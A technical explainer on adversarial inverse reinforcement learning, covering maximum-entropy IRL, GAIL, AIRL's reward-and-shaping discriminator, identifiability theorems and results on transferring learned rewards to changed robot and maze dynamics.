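# Extensions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: metalearning, information bottlenecks, semantic rewards and language

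## How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning works

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) infers a reward function, a rule for scoring states or actions, from recordings of an expert performing a task. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced the algorithm as a way to obtain rewards that stay useful after the environment changes. AIRL trains a policy, which chooses actions, against a classifier, which learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The reward function is part of the classifier.

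Since 2017, other researchers have altered the objective in four main ways. Some metalearned the reward by training it across many related tasks to make a new task easier to learn. Others limited the information that the classifier receives, added hand-written terms such as a penalty for collisions, or gave the reward function an instruction as an extra input. Most of this work aims to make the reward reusable after a change. The agent's body or surroundings may change while its goal stays the same, the goal may change, or a person may phrase a request in a new way. A reward that works well with a damaged robot leg may be useless once the robot has to go somewhere else, so success on one kind of test is weak evidence of success on the others.

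### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and arrives in a next state s′. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. They depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function r assigns a number to every step, and the agent's objective is the expected value of the sum

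r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function r as given, but r can be difficult to write by hand. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even inserting a peg using camera images needs a non-trivial reward. Driving and walking are also hard to score, even though people find them easy to do. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore starts from an expert's demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and searches for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour.

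Behavioural cloning skips the reward and copies the demonstrated actions, using ordinary supervised learning on pairs of states and actions. It tends to need a lot of data, because a small mistake takes the agent into a state that the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes a larger one. A copied policy is also less useful than a reward when the environment changes. If a wall moves, an agent that has memorised the way around the old wall walks into the new one, but a reward for reaching the far side still describes the task. An engineer can then train a new policy on that reward in the changed environment (re-optimisation) instead of running the old policy there without further training (policy transfer).

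Demonstrations do not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that infinitely many rewards could explain the same expert. Fu and colleagues separate two ambiguities: many optimal policies can explain one set of demonstrations, and many rewards can explain one optimal policy. The maximum-entropy method deals with the ambiguity about policies, and most of AIRL's design addresses the remaining ambiguity about rewards.

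### Maximum entropy and the cost of the normalising constant

Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. Their model allows the expert to make mistakes, but makes costly mistakes rare. Let τ be a trajectory, a full sequence of states and actions, and let R(τ) be its total reward. If the dynamics are deterministic, the model gives each possible trajectory the probability

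p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z, the normalising constant or partition function, is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Suppose that there are only two routes, worth 1 and 0. The expert takes the better route with probability e/(e+1), about 73%. If the better route were worth 3, the figure would be about 95%.

Learning the reward is now a maximum-likelihood problem. The reward function has adjustable parameters θ, and the algorithm looks for the values that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of one demonstration is R(τ) − log Z, and its gradient, averaged over the demonstrations, is

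(average of ∇R over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇R over the model's own trajectories).

Each update raises the reward along the expert's paths and lowers it along paths that are likely under the current reward. Learning stops when these changes cancel out on average. Gleave and Toyer show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this procedure is equivalent to choosing the policy with the most random actions among all those that match the expert's average features. Entropy measures that randomness, so the method is called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

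The expense lies in Z. An agent with 4 actions and 50 steps has about 10³⁰ possible action sequences, and Z changes every time θ changes. In a small problem, dynamic programming avoids the enumeration. It works backwards from the last step with three equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · (expected V(s′))

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here Q is the value of taking an action and V is the value of being in a state. The log of summed exponentials is a smooth version of a maximum, so researchers call the procedure soft value iteration. The difference Q − V is the advantage, A(s,a), which measures how good an action is relative to the value of the state. Taking logarithms in the third equation gives log π(a|s) = A(s,a), which is important below.

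With a fixed starting state and deterministic dynamics, Z is exp V(s₀). But this calculation requires visiting every state and knowing the dynamics, which isn't possible for a robot with continuous joint angles and unknown friction. Even where the calculation is feasible, the algorithm must repeat it after each change to the reward, so every step of inverse reinforcement learning requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem.

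Random dynamics complicate this further. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent that can take a long, safe path to a goal or a shortcut that may end badly. Multiplying exp(R) by the transition probabilities can make a successful trip along the shortcut very probable if its reward is high enough, as though the agent could control the random outcome. The usual fix is to maximise causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's actions given what it knows at the time. AIRL builds on this version.

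For larger problems, researchers estimate Z from samples. Guided cost learning, an algorithm from 2016, draws trajectories from a sampling policy q and averages exp(R(τ))/q(τ). This estimate is very noisy if q rarely finds the trajectories with high reward. The algorithm therefore trains q to collect reward while keeping its actions random, and mixes the demonstrations into the samples.

This alternation resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved that the two are equivalent for one form of discriminator. The best possible discriminator outputs p/(p+q), where p is the density of the real data and q is that of the generator. In a GAN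 for images, q is typically unknown, but a policy's action probabilities can be computed, so the discriminator can use the known value of q and learn only p = exp(R)/Z. Training the discriminator therefore also estimates Z. The paper was theoretical and treated each whole trajectory as a single data point.

### Why GAIL leaves no reward behind

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had meanwhile asked why anyone who only wants to imitate an expert should pay for a reward function. Their algorithm, GAIL, trains a discriminator D(s,a) on single pairs of states and actions. With D as the probability that a pair came from the expert, the discriminator maximises

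(average of log D over expert pairs) + (average of log(1 − D) over policy pairs)

and the policy takes reinforcement-learning steps towards pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert. (Ho and Ermon attach the labels the other way round, so their D is high for the policy's pairs.)

For a given policy, the best discriminator compares how often each state-action pair occurs in the expert's behaviour and in the policy's. If a pair occurs three times as often in the expert's, D is 0.75. Up to a constant, the discriminator's best score measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of state-action pairs, which is zero only when they are identical. As the policy reduces this divergence, it comes to visit the same states and take the same actions as the expert.

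GAIL imitates experts well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine control tasks, and on the harder simulated-robot tasks it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. But once the policy behaves like the expert, every state-action pair is equally likely to have come from either, so the discriminator's output D is one half everywhere. The reward, −log(1 − D), is then 0.69 for every step, good or bad, and a new policy trained on it from scratch has nothing to learn from. Stopping earlier helps little, because an unfinished discriminator describes the gap between the expert and one half-trained policy. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) discusses GAIL alongside inverse reinforcement learning but notes that it does not recover the reward function.

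### The AIRL discriminator

AIRL keeps GAIL's single steps and adopts the idea of inserting the policy's own probabilities. Its discriminator has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The policy receives the reward log D − log(1 − D). Since 1 − D = π/(exp(f) + π), the denominators cancel:

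log D − log(1 − D) = log(exp(f)/π) = f − log π.

If the policy gives an action probability 0.2 and exp(f) is 0.8, then D = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. The positive reward makes the action more frequent. If its probability rises to 0.8, D falls to one half and the reward to zero. If it rises further to 0.9, the reward becomes about −0.12, which pushes the probability down again.

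At the end of training, D is one half everywhere, as in GAIL, because f and log π have become equal. Subtracting the policy's contribution leaves f, which still ranks actions. It equals ln 0.8, about −0.22, for the action in the example, and would equal ln 0.05, about −3.0, for an action that the expert takes one time in twenty.

The same identity connects AIRL to maximum entropy. The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so maximising the sum of f − log π is a standard entropy-regularised problem with f as the reward. Fu and colleagues also show that the discriminator's gradient matches a sample-based estimate of the maximum-likelihood gradient if the policy is optimal for the current f. In practice the policy is always somewhat behind, so the training loop approximates maximum likelihood, which it does without computing Z.

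### What an unrestricted f learns

So far f may be any function of state and action. At the optimum, D is one half and the policy equals the expert's policy π_E, so f = log π_E(a|s). If the expert is optimal in the soft sense defined above, log π_E is the optimal policy's advantage function A*, so an unrestricted f converges to A*.

The argument assumes that the expert acts with some randomness. If the expert always takes the same action, every other action has probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the public code library imitation, accordingly requires a stochastic expert policy.

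The advantage is a valid reward in the training environment, since a policy that maximises it behaves like the expert, but it can reward the wrong actions in other environments. If the only opening in the training maze is on the left, the advantage is high for stepping left at the wall, because that leads to the target. When the opening is moved to the right, the same advantage still rewards stepping left.

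### Reward shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had identified the general pattern behind this problem in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added part, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is a shaping term. Over a trajectory, the discounted shaping terms form a telescoping sum, in which the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later steps cancel in the same way. If the trajectory is long enough for the final term to become negligible, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can affect the starting state, so the optimal policy stays the same. Shaping can make learning faster in the original environment because it rewards the agent early for moves that lead to reward later. But because the optimal policy is the same with or without shaping, we cannot tell from demonstrations of optimal behaviour whether the true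 reward contains a shaping term.

The cancellation depends on the next state that actually follows an action. A reward that depends only on s and a builds in an assumption about that state, and the assumption fails when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states, S, A and B, and no discounting. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Returning to S gives a reward of +1 from A and −1 from B, so the best policy moves back and forth between S and A. If Φ is 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B, the shaped reward is +1 for taking a in S, −1 for taking b in S, and 0 for either return, which produces the same optimal behaviour. If the two actions are then swapped, so that a leads to B, the shaped reward for a in S is still +1. The agent therefore keeps choosing a and receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

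### Splitting f into a reward and a shaping term

AIRL's answer is to give shaping a place of its own. The final version of the algorithm restricts f to

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward estimate, and h plays the part of Φ. Under deterministic dynamics, if the true reward r depends only on the state, the expert's advantage has the same form:

A*(s,a) = r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

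Since f converges to A*, we can match the two expressions term by term. The function g should recover the true reward and h the optimal value function V*, each up to a constant, if the dynamics link the states closely enough. When transitions are random, a single observed transition gives only a noisy sample of the advantage, so this proof no longer establishes the exact match.

The discriminator needs h even when the aim is a reward that depends on the state alone. At the optimum, f must equal log π_E(a|s), which differs between actions in the same state, and a function of s alone cannot represent that difference. With h, f also depends on the action through the state it leads to. During training, h absorbs the information about which moves are promising in this particular environment, leaving g with the part that describes the task.

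The general form of the algorithm also allows g to depend on the action. Because g can then absorb the shaping, Fu and colleagues tested both variants. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) object to restricting g to states because the true reward in locomotion tasks usually includes a penalty for large actions, such as high motor torques, which no function of the state alone can represent.

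### The training loop

Training proceeds as follows.

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert, and initialise the policy and the two functions g and h.
2. Run the current policy in the training environment and record its trajectories.
3. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to classify transitions as the expert's or the policy's. This step adjusts g and h, while π(a|s) enters as a known number.
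4. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D) for each of the policy's transitions.
5. Improve the policy on these rewards with any reinforcement-learning method, then return to step 2.

The loop doesn't require a model of the dynamics, only the ability to run the policy and observe what happens. In their continuous-control experiments, Fu and colleagues updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. They represented g with a linear function and h with a small two-layer neural network.

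Late in training, the policy already resembles the expert, so the discriminator gets few examples of clumsy behaviour and can lose what it had learned about it. The resulting reward may separate excellent behaviour from good while giving poor guidance to a new policy trained on it from scratch. To reduce this effect, Fu and colleagues mixed policy samples from the previous 20 iterations into the discriminator's training data.

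### The original experiments

The demonstrations in all of the original experiments came from policies trained on a known reward, which the researchers hid from the learning algorithm. This gave them a true reward to compare its results against.

The first experiment used randomly generated decision processes with 16 states and 4 actions. Any action taken in state 0 gave a reward of 1, all other actions gave 0, and the agent always started in state 1. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage function when it could also depend on the action. The researchers then drew new transition probabilities and optimised a new policy on each learned reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while the one trained on the state-action reward did only marginally better than choosing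 actions at random.

The two larger experiments used simulated physics. In the maze, a point mass has to reach a target behind a wall. The way around the wall is on the left during training and on the right at test time. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forward. The researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs, which makes the old gait useless, so the ant has to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs. For AIRL and GAN-GCL (Fu and colleagues' name for the whole-trajectory method of Finn and colleagues), the researchers trained a new policy on the learned reward in the altered environment. GAIL has no reusable reward, so they ran its old policy instead.

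| Method | Inputs to the reward | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, re-optimised | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, re-optimised | state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, re-optimised | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, re-optimised | state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transfer | none | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

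The scores are means of 5 runs, and higher is better. In the maze, a policy trained on the reward learned by state-only AIRL scores almost as high as one trained on the true reward. On the ant, state-only AIRL's reward is the only learned reward that produces forward movement, though the resulting score is about 41% of the score with the true reward.

The most striking comparison in the table, 130.3 for state-only AIRL against −58.8 for GAIL, is also the least fair, because the AIRL policy was retrained in the body with two working legs and the GAIL policy was not. A better control is AIRL with a state-action reward, which was also retrained and scored −41.4. The two versions of AIRL differ only in whether the reward could depend on the action, so the gap between them is good evidence for the argument about shaping. The table gives no measure of spread across the 5 runs, which would matter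 more if the gap were smaller. Qureshi and colleagues later repeated both tests, with standard deviations, and again found the state-only version ahead. Their ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over, and they attribute the method's remaining shortfall on that test to the missing torque penalty.

Fu and colleagues also tested plain imitation, with 50 demonstrations per task and no change to the environment. The state-action version of AIRL and GAIL performed about equally. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, AIRL scored 1839.8 and GAIL 1642.8, compared with 1811.2 for the expert. On the intact ant, AIRL scored 1238.6 and GAIL 1358.7. GAN-GCL scored −670.7 on the half-cheetah, where random actions score −988.4, which supports AIRL's use of single steps instead of whole trajectories. The state-only version of AIRL scored 891.9 on the half-cheetah, less than half the state-action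 version's score. A user of AIRL may therefore have to choose between a reward that produces good imitation in the original environment and one that still works after the environment changes.

All of the transfer tests change the dynamics and keep the goal. The target in the maze never moves, and the ant always has to go forward. Fu and colleagues' project page likewise describes scenarios in which the reward function remains the same. The better the algorithm works, the more closely its learned reward matches that one goal. If the target moved to another corner of the maze, a perfectly recovered reward would still send the agent to the original corner.

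## When a learned reward can be reused

### Three kinds of change

Suppose a kitchen robot has learned a reward from recordings of people carrying cups to the sink. If its owner then fits a weaker arm, the dynamics are new, because the same motor command has a different effect, but the goal is still to get the cups to the sink. If the owner decides to keep the cups in a cupboard instead, the robot has a new goal. If the people in the recordings were following the request "take the cup to the sink", then "put the mug in the basin" is a new instruction with the same goal.

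Each change requires something different from the reward. Under new dynamics, the reward should depend on the desired outcome, not on how the old arm achieved it. For a new goal, the reward function needs the goal as an extra input, and training on enough goals to score an unfamiliar one sensibly. For a new instruction, the extra input is text. The function must return the same scores for two phrasings of the same request, but different scores when changing one word changes the task (for example, from "in the sink" to "beside the sink"). A new instruction may also describe a new goal, and an experiment that changes both at once can't show which caused a failure.

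Theoretical work on reusing rewards is mostly about ambiguity. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so reuse is guaranteed to work only if all of them lead to equally good behaviour after the environment changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the differences between rewards that each data source leaves undetected with the differences that don't matter for each use of the reward. For example, shaping a reward doesn't affect policy training in the original environment, but it can change the result of training in a changed environment.

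*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources of ambiguity: constant rewards, rescaling, and pairs of rewards that differ in substance but fit the same behaviour in one environment. The maximum-entropy model removes the first two if the expert's level of randomness is known, because an expert with a constant reward would act at random, and scaling up a reward makes the expert's mistakes rarer. The third remains, and AIRL's theorems address it.

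### The two AIRL theorems

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, for a given collection of dynamics, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They prove two theorems, both for a true reward that depends only on the state:

- If a state-only reward explains the expert's policy in the training environment, and that environment satisfies a condition called decomposability, then the reward is disentangled for all dynamics.
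- If a reward is disentangled for all dynamics, then it must be state-only.

An environment is decomposable if every state is linked with every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are linked directly if the agent can reach either of them in a single move from the same state. For example, a fork in a corridor links the cell on its left with the cell on its right. If A is linked with B, and B with C, then A is also linked with C.

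The proof of the first theorem starts from two rewards, r and r′, with the same optimal policy. In the maximum-entropy model this means that their Q-values differ only by some function f(s) that doesn't depend on the action. Substituting this into the equation for Q gives

r′(s) = r(s) + γ · (expected f(s′)) − f(s)

so r′ is r plus a shaping term. Since r′(s), r(s) and f(s) are the same for every action in s, the expected f(s′) must be the same for every action too. Under deterministic dynamics, f therefore has a single value across all the states that the agent can reach from s in one move. Those states are linked, so we can follow the links through the environment and conclude that f has the same value c everywhere. The shaping term is then γc − c, and r′ differs from r only by a constant.

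Adding a constant to the reward does not change the optimal policy in a task that never ends, which is the setting of the theorem. The constant matters if the agent can end the task early, because a positive constant rewards the agent for every extra step.

For the second theorem, Fu and colleagues use the previous section's example with states S, A and B, where swapping two actions made an action-dependent reward harmful. When the true reward depends on states alone, a reward that depends on actions cannot remain safe under all dynamics. The theorem doesn't rule out action-dependent rewards in general. If the expert cares about actions, the true reward depends on them too, and it is trivially disentangled for all dynamics because it always agrees with itself.

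### A state-only reward that fails

Restricting the reward to states is not enough without the condition on links. For example, suppose an environment has four states in two groups, X = {x1, x2} and Y = {y1, y2}. Every move switches group, and the agent can choose either state in the other group. The true reward is 1 at y1 and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. We then add a shaping term with Φ = 0 on X and Φ = 10 on Y.

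| State | True reward r | Φ now | Φ after the move | Shaped reward r + 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| y1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | −9 |
| y2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The shaped reward is still state-only, because every move from a given state leads to the same value of Φ. It also produces the same behaviour, because an agent in X must go to y1 or y2, and y1 is better by 1 under both rewards. AIRL's discriminator cannot distinguish the two rewards, since its second function, h, can offset the difference, leaving the discriminator's output for each transition unchanged.

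Suppose the test environment also lets the agent stay where it is. Under the shaped reward, staying in X is worth 9 per step, or 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 in total. Moving to y1 and staying there is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−90) = −72. The agent therefore stays in X and collects a true reward of zero, although it could collect 9 by moving to y1 and staying there. If the agent starts at y1, the shaped reward makes it leave.

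The example works because no decision in the training environment affects how often the agent visits each group. A bonus for being in X therefore doesn't affect the agent's behavior until it can choose to stay there. State x1 is linked with x2 and y1 with y2, but the groups aren't linked with each other, because no state can reach both in one move. With Φ = 0 on X, any value on Y above about 0.53, not just 10, keeps the agent in X. AIRL won't necessarily learn such a reward, but the demonstrations don't rule it out.

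A chessboard has the same structure. An agent that must move one square up, down, left or right at every step alternates between light and dark squares, so demonstrations on the board can't reveal a general preference for light squares. Many grid mazes avoid this problem because an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. One square beside a wall is enough, since from there the agent can stay on the same colour by walking into the wall or reach the other colour by moving away. Fu and colleagues note that adding a "stay" transition at every state satisfies the condition if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. They report that all the environments in their experiments meet the condition.

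### The exact condition

The step in the proof that concludes f has a single value works for deterministic dynamics but not for random ones, because equal expected values don't imply equal values. Suppose one action leads to a state where f is 1, and another leads with equal probability to a state where f is 0 or one where f is 2. Both actions have an expected f of 1, so they satisfy the equation even though f varies.

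*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that Fu and colleagues never state exactly how the choice of actions enters their condition, and that the condition is insufficient under some interpretations. For example, in an environment with only one action and fully random transitions, every state is linked with every other. But the expert never chooses anything, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward.

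Cao and colleagues replace the condition with an exact one. It concerns functions of the state whose expected value after the next move doesn't depend on the agent's action in any state. If a state-only reward fits the expert, the demonstrations determine it up to a constant exactly when the only such functions are constant. The two-group example fails this condition because its Φ, which equals 0 on X and 10 on Y, is such a function but is not constant.

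Checking for links is enough when the dynamics are deterministic. It is also enough when, in every state, the agent has at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. Effects are independent if no action's next-state probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. A robot with two buttons and ten possible outcomes per press has too few actions, so its designer would have to check the exact condition.

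These results assume perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. With a finite number of demonstrations, the reward can be hard to learn even in an environment that satisfies the condition. Cao and colleagues note that the relevant equations must also be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policy don't become large errors in the reward. On a large chessboard with one square where the agent can wait, only the expert's behaviour around that square distinguishes a preference for light squares from no preference. If the expert seldom goes there, the demonstrations give little evidence about which reward is correct, despite the theoretical guarantee.

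### Learning from several environments

A second environment can also remove the ambiguity, and this method allows rewards that depend on actions. Cao and colleagues first describe every reward that fits one expert. For any function v of the state, the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v(s′))

has π as its optimal policy and v as its value function. (The formula is for the standard amount of randomness; otherwise a known factor multiplies the logarithm.) The demonstrations determine π but leave v completely free.

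In the random decision processes that Fu and colleagues used, with 16 states and 4 actions, an action-dependent reward consists of 64 numbers. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides 48 independent numbers and leaves 16 unknown. A second expert with the same reward in a different environment provides another 48 and introduces 16 new unknowns, the values of its own v. This is usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

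The environments have to differ in the right way, however. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains Cao and colleagues' requirement in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same altered reward. In the example with S, A and B, an expert in the version with swapped actions would choose b in S, while the harmful shaped reward favors a, so observing this expert rules that reward out. But in both versions every move goes from S to A or B, or from A or B back to S. This is the same two-group structure as before, so a bonus for being in S would fit both experts.

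*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts, and to two experts who share an environment but discount the future at different rates. Different discount rates can separate immediate from later rewards, because a less patient expert gives up more future reward to get a reward now. They would not help with the two groups, where neither expert can control how long it spends in each. The learner also has to know the discount factors. In a toy problem with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found a reward that fitted the demonstrations for every pair of discount factors tried, but about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to what the paper calls new tasks. If the learner has guessed the discount factors, a good fit to two experts is therefore only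 weak evidence for a reward.

A deadline can serve a similar purpose. An expert that is running out of time gives less weight to the future, so its behaviour near the end shows the immediate reward more directly. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the reward in deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis of tasks with a deadline to random environments. Among other conditions, they require some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state. The two-group environment also fails this requirement, because an agent that starts in X is always back in X after an even number of moves.

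Collecting demonstrations in many environments takes a lot of work, so in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose where to observe the expert. It first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then selects the dynamics that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for transfer to any dynamics, and its rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. They also report that the method needs significantly fewer demonstrations in experiments. For AIRL, which learns from one environment, this suggests that a few demonstrations with a different body or floor plan may be more useful than many more in the original one.

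### When the expert's environment is not the learner's

AIRL runs its policy in the same environment in which the expert acted. This isn't always possible, for example when the demonstrations come from a different model of car. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a maximum-entropy learner that tries to visit states as often as the expert did, but under its own dynamics. They compare it with a learner whose demonstrations come from its own environment. The loss in total reward is at most

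γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · d

where R_max is the largest absolute value of the true reward, and d is the largest difference between the two environments for any state and action. To compute d, one adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 90d. Total reward then lies between −10 and 10, so the bound is informative only when d is below about 0.22. If a wall moves and a deterministic action now leads to a different cell, d is 2 and the bound is 180. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so no better general formula of this kind exists. The bound is useful for judging whether a simulator is accurate enough, but it is uninformative for changes as large as a moved wall.

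There may also be no policy in the learner's environment that visits each state as often as the expert did. For example, a slow car can't spend as much time at high speed as a fast one. Viano and colleagues give a test for whether a matching policy exists and propose an algorithm that trains against the worst dynamics within a chosen distance of the learner's own.

### The random-matrix argument

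Several groups that used AIRL after 2017 reported poor transfer, and some researchers blamed the decomposability condition, which they considered unrealistic. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) proposes a different condition, argues that large environments nearly always satisfy it, and concludes that the failures come from how people train AIRL.

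Their condition uses the matrix P, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the expert moves from state i to state j. P averages over the expert's actions. If there are n states and I is the identity matrix, the condition is

rank(P − I) = n − 1.

The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows. Each row of P adds up to 1, so P − I turns every constant function into zero, and its rank can't exceed n − 1. The condition therefore means that constant functions are the only ones P − I turns into zero.

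The proof begins with the equation from Fu and colleagues' first theorem. Let b be the difference between the learned reward and the true one. Averaging over the expert's actions gives

(γP − I) f = b.

Zhang and colleagues then let γ approach 1 and show that, under the rank condition, the only solutions when b = 0 are constant. But b is unknown, and the proof was meant to show that it is constant. Every f satisfies the averaged equation for some b. The original theorem restricts f by requiring the equation to hold for each action separately, and averaging over actions removes this restriction.

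In the two-group example, P − I for the expert's policy has rank 3 with 4 states, as the condition requires, but the demonstrations do not identify the reward. Letting γ approach 1 doesn't help, because the agent still has no control over how often it visits each group. The rank condition holds whenever the expert can eventually get from any state to any other, including on the chessboard, so it can't be sufficient for transfer.

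The second part of the argument covers environments with unknown transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues model each row of the transition matrix P as random, drawing n numbers from an exponential distribution and dividing them by their sum. They prove that P − I then has one singular value of exactly 0, while the others very probably differ from 1 by at most order n^(−1/4). (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors, and a very small one would make the equations sensitive to small errors.) When n is large, every entry of P is close to 1/n, so apart from an averaging effect P is almost zero, and P − I behaves like −I. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with the theorem.

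This model lets the agent jump from any state to any other in one step, whereas a robot in a physical environment can only reach nearby positions. An example is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around, where the agent moves to each of the four neighbouring cells with equal probability. The grid has 2,500 states, as in the larger simulation, but each row of P has only 4 non-zero entries. The smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is about 0.004, far below 1.

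Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to allow for obstacles around a limited number of states. Their maze simulation sets the probability of entering a barrier to zero and keeps the random model everywhere else, so the simulated agent can still jump across the maze. Even so, the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers get wider, and they think this is because the barriers become too large for the theorem. They did not measure a transition matrix for an actual maze or for the ant, and the comparison with the grid suggests that neither matrix would fit the model.

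Their claim about training has better support. On-policy reinforcement-learning algorithms learn only from the current policy's behaviour. Off-policy algorithms also reuse older data, so they need less new experience, but they require a correction for the difference between the old and new policies. Zhang and colleagues argue that this correction adds variance to the updates and makes the learned reward unreliable. Their derivation multiplies variances as if the correction and the rest of the update were independent, which they generally aren't, so it is a plausible explanation rather than a proof.

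Zhang and colleagues learned the reward with either proximal policy optimisation (PPO, on-policy) or soft actor-critic (SAC, off-policy), then trained a new policy on it with either algorithm. They tested all four combinations on three changes of maze and two changes to the ant's body (disabled legs and legs twice as long), using five random seeds. Learning the reward with PPO and the new policy with SAC did best overall and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

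This is good evidence that the choice of algorithm can ruin transfer in an environment where transfer is possible. It doesn't show that transfer is possible in most environments, because the experiments mainly use the maze and the ant on which AIRL had already succeeded. An engineer whose learned reward fails should check both the algorithm and the environment. The algorithm is easier to change, but no algorithm can recover information missing from the demonstrations.

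### What a state-only reward cannot express

A state-only reward cannot capture a preference between actions that lead to the same state, a limitation that Qureshi and colleagues noted for motor torques. Suppose that a robot can close a drawer with a gentle push or a violent one, and that the state records only whether the drawer is closed. A state-only reward gives both pushes the same value, even if the expert always chose the gentle one.

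Cao and colleagues' analysis makes it possible to detect this in the demonstrations. If a state-only reward explains the expert, then for any two actions a and b in the same state

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ · (expected v after a − expected v after b)

for some function v. For the two pushes the right-hand side is zero, so the expert would have to choose them equally often. An expert who prefers the gentle push violates the equation, and no state-only reward fits. For such cases Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v that comes closest to satisfying all the equations, which gives a reward that depends on actions as little as possible.

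Viano and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that the right action for a goal depends on the dynamics, so a learner in a different environment shouldn't reuse a reward for particular actions. This argument is convincing for steering commands but much less so for energy use or motor wear, which the designer wants to limit in any environment. With only one environment, a learner has no general way to tell a lasting dislike of violent pushes from a preference that the old dynamics created. It can tell them apart using demonstrations under several dynamics, if the dynamics differ enough.

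### Why the theorems do not cover a new goal

Every result so far assumes a fixed true reward. Fu and colleagues define a disentangled reward by comparing two optimal policies as the dynamics change but the true reward does not. Cao and colleagues' two-environment theorem requires both experts to share a reward, and Villin and colleagues' guarantee covers any dynamics but only the one expert reward.

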